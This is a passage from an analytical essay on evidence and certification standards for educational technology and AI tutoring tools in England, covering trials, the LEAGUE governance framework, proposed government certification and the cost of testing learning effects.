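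The Turkish experiment can be used to test the criteria. If a company had applied with GPT Base, the chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, and had submitted only the practice results, it could have shown large gains, satisfied students and a plausible theory of tutoring. The search for negative effects would have been the step most likely to expose the problem, because an exam without the chatbot is an obvious way to check for them. But the college designed the criteria for flexible use with products at different stages, so a young product might win recognition before the company had looked for negative effects.

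A company can also meet the first step under impact by showing a benefit to teachers alone. There is good evidence of this kind for Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that makes teaching materials. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a randomised trial with 464 teachers in 108 primary schools. Teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the comparison group. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the saving compared with using no AI is probably larger. Teachers' use of Aila declined during the ten-week trial, and fewer than one in five thought it had meaningfully influenced their teaching. The results don't show whether Aila affected how much pupils learned.

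In the pilot, the board found that evidence is often fragmented and out of line with educational needs, and that most of the many claims companies make are "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*). The products may still be useful and harmless, but a school cannot tell from a supplier's website. The *EdTech Scan Report* (2026) from THUAS, a university of applied sciences in The Hague, found a similar problem for universities. It examined what is publicly available on 11 widely used tools and found that information on AI, equity and effectiveness was limited and fragmented. Suppliers may hold better evidence privately, but a buyer choosing between products would not see it.

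### From voluntary standards to certificates

The British government was slow to make any of this mandatory. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that, during debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the government rejected amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology and said only that it would "consider consulting" on a certification scheme for generative AI. The foundation campaigns for such standards, but its account of the vote is consistent with the government's later announcements.

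In October 2026 the department said it would consult on certifying edtech, without saying what the standards would be. Schools Week's *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (2026) links the plan to the evidence board's finding that schools struggle to identify products that would meet their needs. According to Tes's *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026), an education minister warned of an edtech "Wild West" in early November and said the government was looking at a code of practice for products. A week later the department opened its consultation.

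*Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) describes a proposed scheme that the department would run itself. It would cover products such as management information systems and filtering tools, and ministers could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Lucas traces the plan to an ICO report that identified recurring compliance gaps among edtech companies. The code of practice is at an earlier stage.

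The consultation says that accreditation will focus on safety. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Turner, 2026) quotes its proposal that companies design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, so the scheme could give some legal weight to the concerns behind the four new sections. That depends largely on how the department defines developmental harm. A chatbot that lowers pupils' exam scores by five points might count as harmful under a broad definition but only as ineffective under a narrow one. Under the narrow definition, schools would get a government certificate for safety but would still have to judge teaching value themselves, using the evidence that the pilot found so poor.

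### LEAGUE and other proposed frameworks

Academic proposals go further than governments do, partly because no one is required to implement them. In Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's LEAGUE framework, a university reviews a system under six headings: lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. They apply it to the early-alert system described in the first section, which contacts students whose risk score reaches 60.

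Their example becomes clearer with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 students take the courses, that the four warning signs count equally, and that in a given week 60 students show at least three signs and another 140 show exactly two. With the threshold at 60, advisers contact 60 students. At 40 they contact 200. If each case takes 15 minutes, the weekly work grows from 15 hours to 50. The middle column of this table follows Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, and the last one applies their questions to the change:

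| Heading | Question when the alert starts at 60 | What a change to 40 reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | May the university combine these data, and is the score part of the student's record? | Very little, because the data are the same |
| Equity | Do missed logins show risk, or long commutes and shared devices? | Whether the 140 new students are mainly commuters |
| Agency | Do students know about the score, and can they question it? | Whether the university should tell students that the rule has changed |
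| Governance | Who approved the score, and who answers for errors? | Who may change the threshold, and on what evidence |
| Utility | Does the system improve support, or only produce more alerts? | Whether a message still helps when advisers write three times as many |
| Ethics by design | Did staff test the wording and receive training before the launch? | Whether the wording suits students at lower risk |

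Legal reviewers would hardly notice the change from 60 to 40, although it more than triples the number of students the university treats as at risk. LEAGUE requires a committee to discuss the change, which is an advantage over a check of data flows.

The framework does not tell the committee what to decide. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar accept this and say that it structures the conversation without forcing a single answer. Two universities could work through all six headings in good faith and choose different thresholds. The utility heading could settle the matter, but it requires data. For one term, the university could write to a randomly chosen half of the students who score between 40 and 59 and compare how many pass in each half. Wisconsin ran its dropout system for years without such a test.

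#### The comparison table

The case for LEAGUE rests heavily on the table, mentioned in the first section, that rates FERPA, the GDPR, Jisc's code of practice and DELICATE, a checklist for learning analytics, under LEAGUE's own six headings. Because those headings define LEAGUE, it was almost certain to score full marks. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar did the rating themselves, describe no rule for telling "addressed" from "partial", and report no second reader.

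Several of the marks still look wrong. FERPA gets no credit for agency, but Varadaraju and Vijayakumar define agency to include students' access to their own information and a way to contest inaccurate interpretations. FERPA's rights to see records and request corrections deserve at least partial credit. The GDPR gets no credit for design, although its Article 25 requires data protection by design. DELICATE gets no credit for utility, although its first step is for an institution to explain why it wants to use learning analytics and what value that would add.

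Giving the older instruments better marks would narrow the gap between them and LEAGUE but not close it. Neither law addresses whether an early-alert system helps students, and the GDPR's design duty covers data, not the wording of an adviser's message. The table also records only which subjects each instrument mentions, not whether the instrument changes what a university does. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar state that LEAGUE is an unvalidated conceptual model, and they want experts to review it and universities to try it.

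They also describe five levels of maturity, from "compliance only" to "AI-ready governance". The order assumes that institutions already comply with the law, which the EDDS Institute's audits of edtech suppliers give reason to doubt. In *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work*, Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong set out ten criteria for certifying edtech from the Digital Futures Commission, a British research programme on children's digital lives. The first is full compliance with the ICO's Children's Code. They treat obeying existing law as companies' most urgent task, which fits the audit findings better than the five levels do.

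### The Council of Europe's plans

The Council of Europe's expert committee is due to deliver an evaluation framework for edtech and a proposal for a legal instrument by 31 December 2026. These might lead to an international measure of how edtech affects learners, which could spare each country from developing its own.

The evaluation framework is more immediately useful than the legal instrument, because a ministry could adopt it straight away. It would fill the gap that Chumachenko and colleagues found when they looked for indicators specific to education. The legal instrument is much further off, and its force would depend on its form. A recommendation would not be binding, and a convention would bind only the states that ratify it, as with the Council's general convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

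### Cost and weak evidence

Tests of learning need many pupils because the effects are small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss that GPT Base caused, researchers need roughly 390 pupils in each group if they assign pupils individually. Schools usually have to assign whole classes, and pupils in a class resemble one another, so more pupils are needed. If classes have 25 pupils and 15 percent of the variation in scores is between classes, each group needs about 1,800 pupils, or 72 classes. Good data on earlier attainment would reduce that number a lot, but a trial in ten classes would still probably miss the effect.

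In the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Project*, companies told the board that the cost and complexity of gathering evidence are obstacles, especially for small firms. A strict evidence requirement could therefore favour Google and Microsoft over a small company with a better maths tutoring tool.

Public money can answer part of this objection. *£23m expansion of edtech and AI pilot* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) describes a four-year programme to try out AI and edtech in more than 1,000 schools and colleges in England, or less than £23,000 for each in total. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, will help to run it, according to *EEF to take partner role in national Testbed programme*. The plan is for up to 100 rapid evaluations, followed by large trials of selected products with £7 million from the charity. This order makes sense given the numbers above, as long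 as nobody treats a favourable rapid evaluation as proof of learning. The programme also moves the cost from the companies that sell the products to taxpayers and the charity.

The evidence behind the rules is thin too. England's hint rule relies on a few short trials whose results do not all agree, and the department says it may extend or modify its list as research develops. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* reports that only four of 56 research reviews on edtech specifically included children with special educational needs, and almost none looked at differences by gender or family background. Like the evidence board, *Reconfiguring EdTech Evidence*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, describes the evidence that schools rely on when buying edtech as lacking.

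Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, doubts that more trials are the answer. She argues that England has spent 15 years building ways to test whether interventions work, and may have become good at answering the wrong questions, since better evidence about interventions does not by itself overcome disadvantage. Her objection is strong against a system that reports only average test scores, because an average gain can hide a wider gap between strong and weak pupils, and test scores do not show whether a child has stopped asking her teacher for help. It is weaker against trials in general, because researchers can also measure gaps, persistence and help-seeking.

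Weak evidence is a bigger problem for some of the department's rules than for others. The hint rule, which tells suppliers to withhold worked examples, depends on the department being right about what helps children learn, and it may be wrong. The impact plan is far less specific but easier to defend, because the department needs to know much less to tell suppliers to state a hypothesis, choose a measure and check the results.

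### Vague rules and box-ticking

Under the standards, suppliers should "make every effort" to prevent cognitive deskilling, and show a solution only after a pupil has made a "genuine" attempt. Engineers will have to decide whether typing x = 5 at random counts. *Call for Submissions*, from the Oxford group AIEOU, invites imagined examples of products that meet the standards, products that clearly fail and borderline cases. A government certification scheme could clarify the wording further if it published its reasons for refusing certificates.

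The more serious danger is that certification becomes box-ticking. The EDDS Institute reports that certification frameworks around the world make strong commitments to ethics and children's rights but have weak means of checking them, though it promotes its own audits as the remedy. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance would predict the same. An English certificate could be especially persuasive because it would come from the government. The department also promotes the kind of product it would be certifying. Phillipson has said that AI could "superpower" every child's learning.

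The best protection is to test what a product does rather than rely on what its maker has written. Several of the new standards suit this well. An inspector with a pupil's login could ask a maths chatbot for the answers to 50 equations and count how many it solves before she has attempted any herself. She could also flatter it, ignore its time limit and tell it at midnight that nobody will help her, then compare its responses with the standards. This would take an afternoon and need repeating after each update. It would not show whether a term of hints leaves children better at algebra, so a certificate based on the inspection should state that it does not cover learning.
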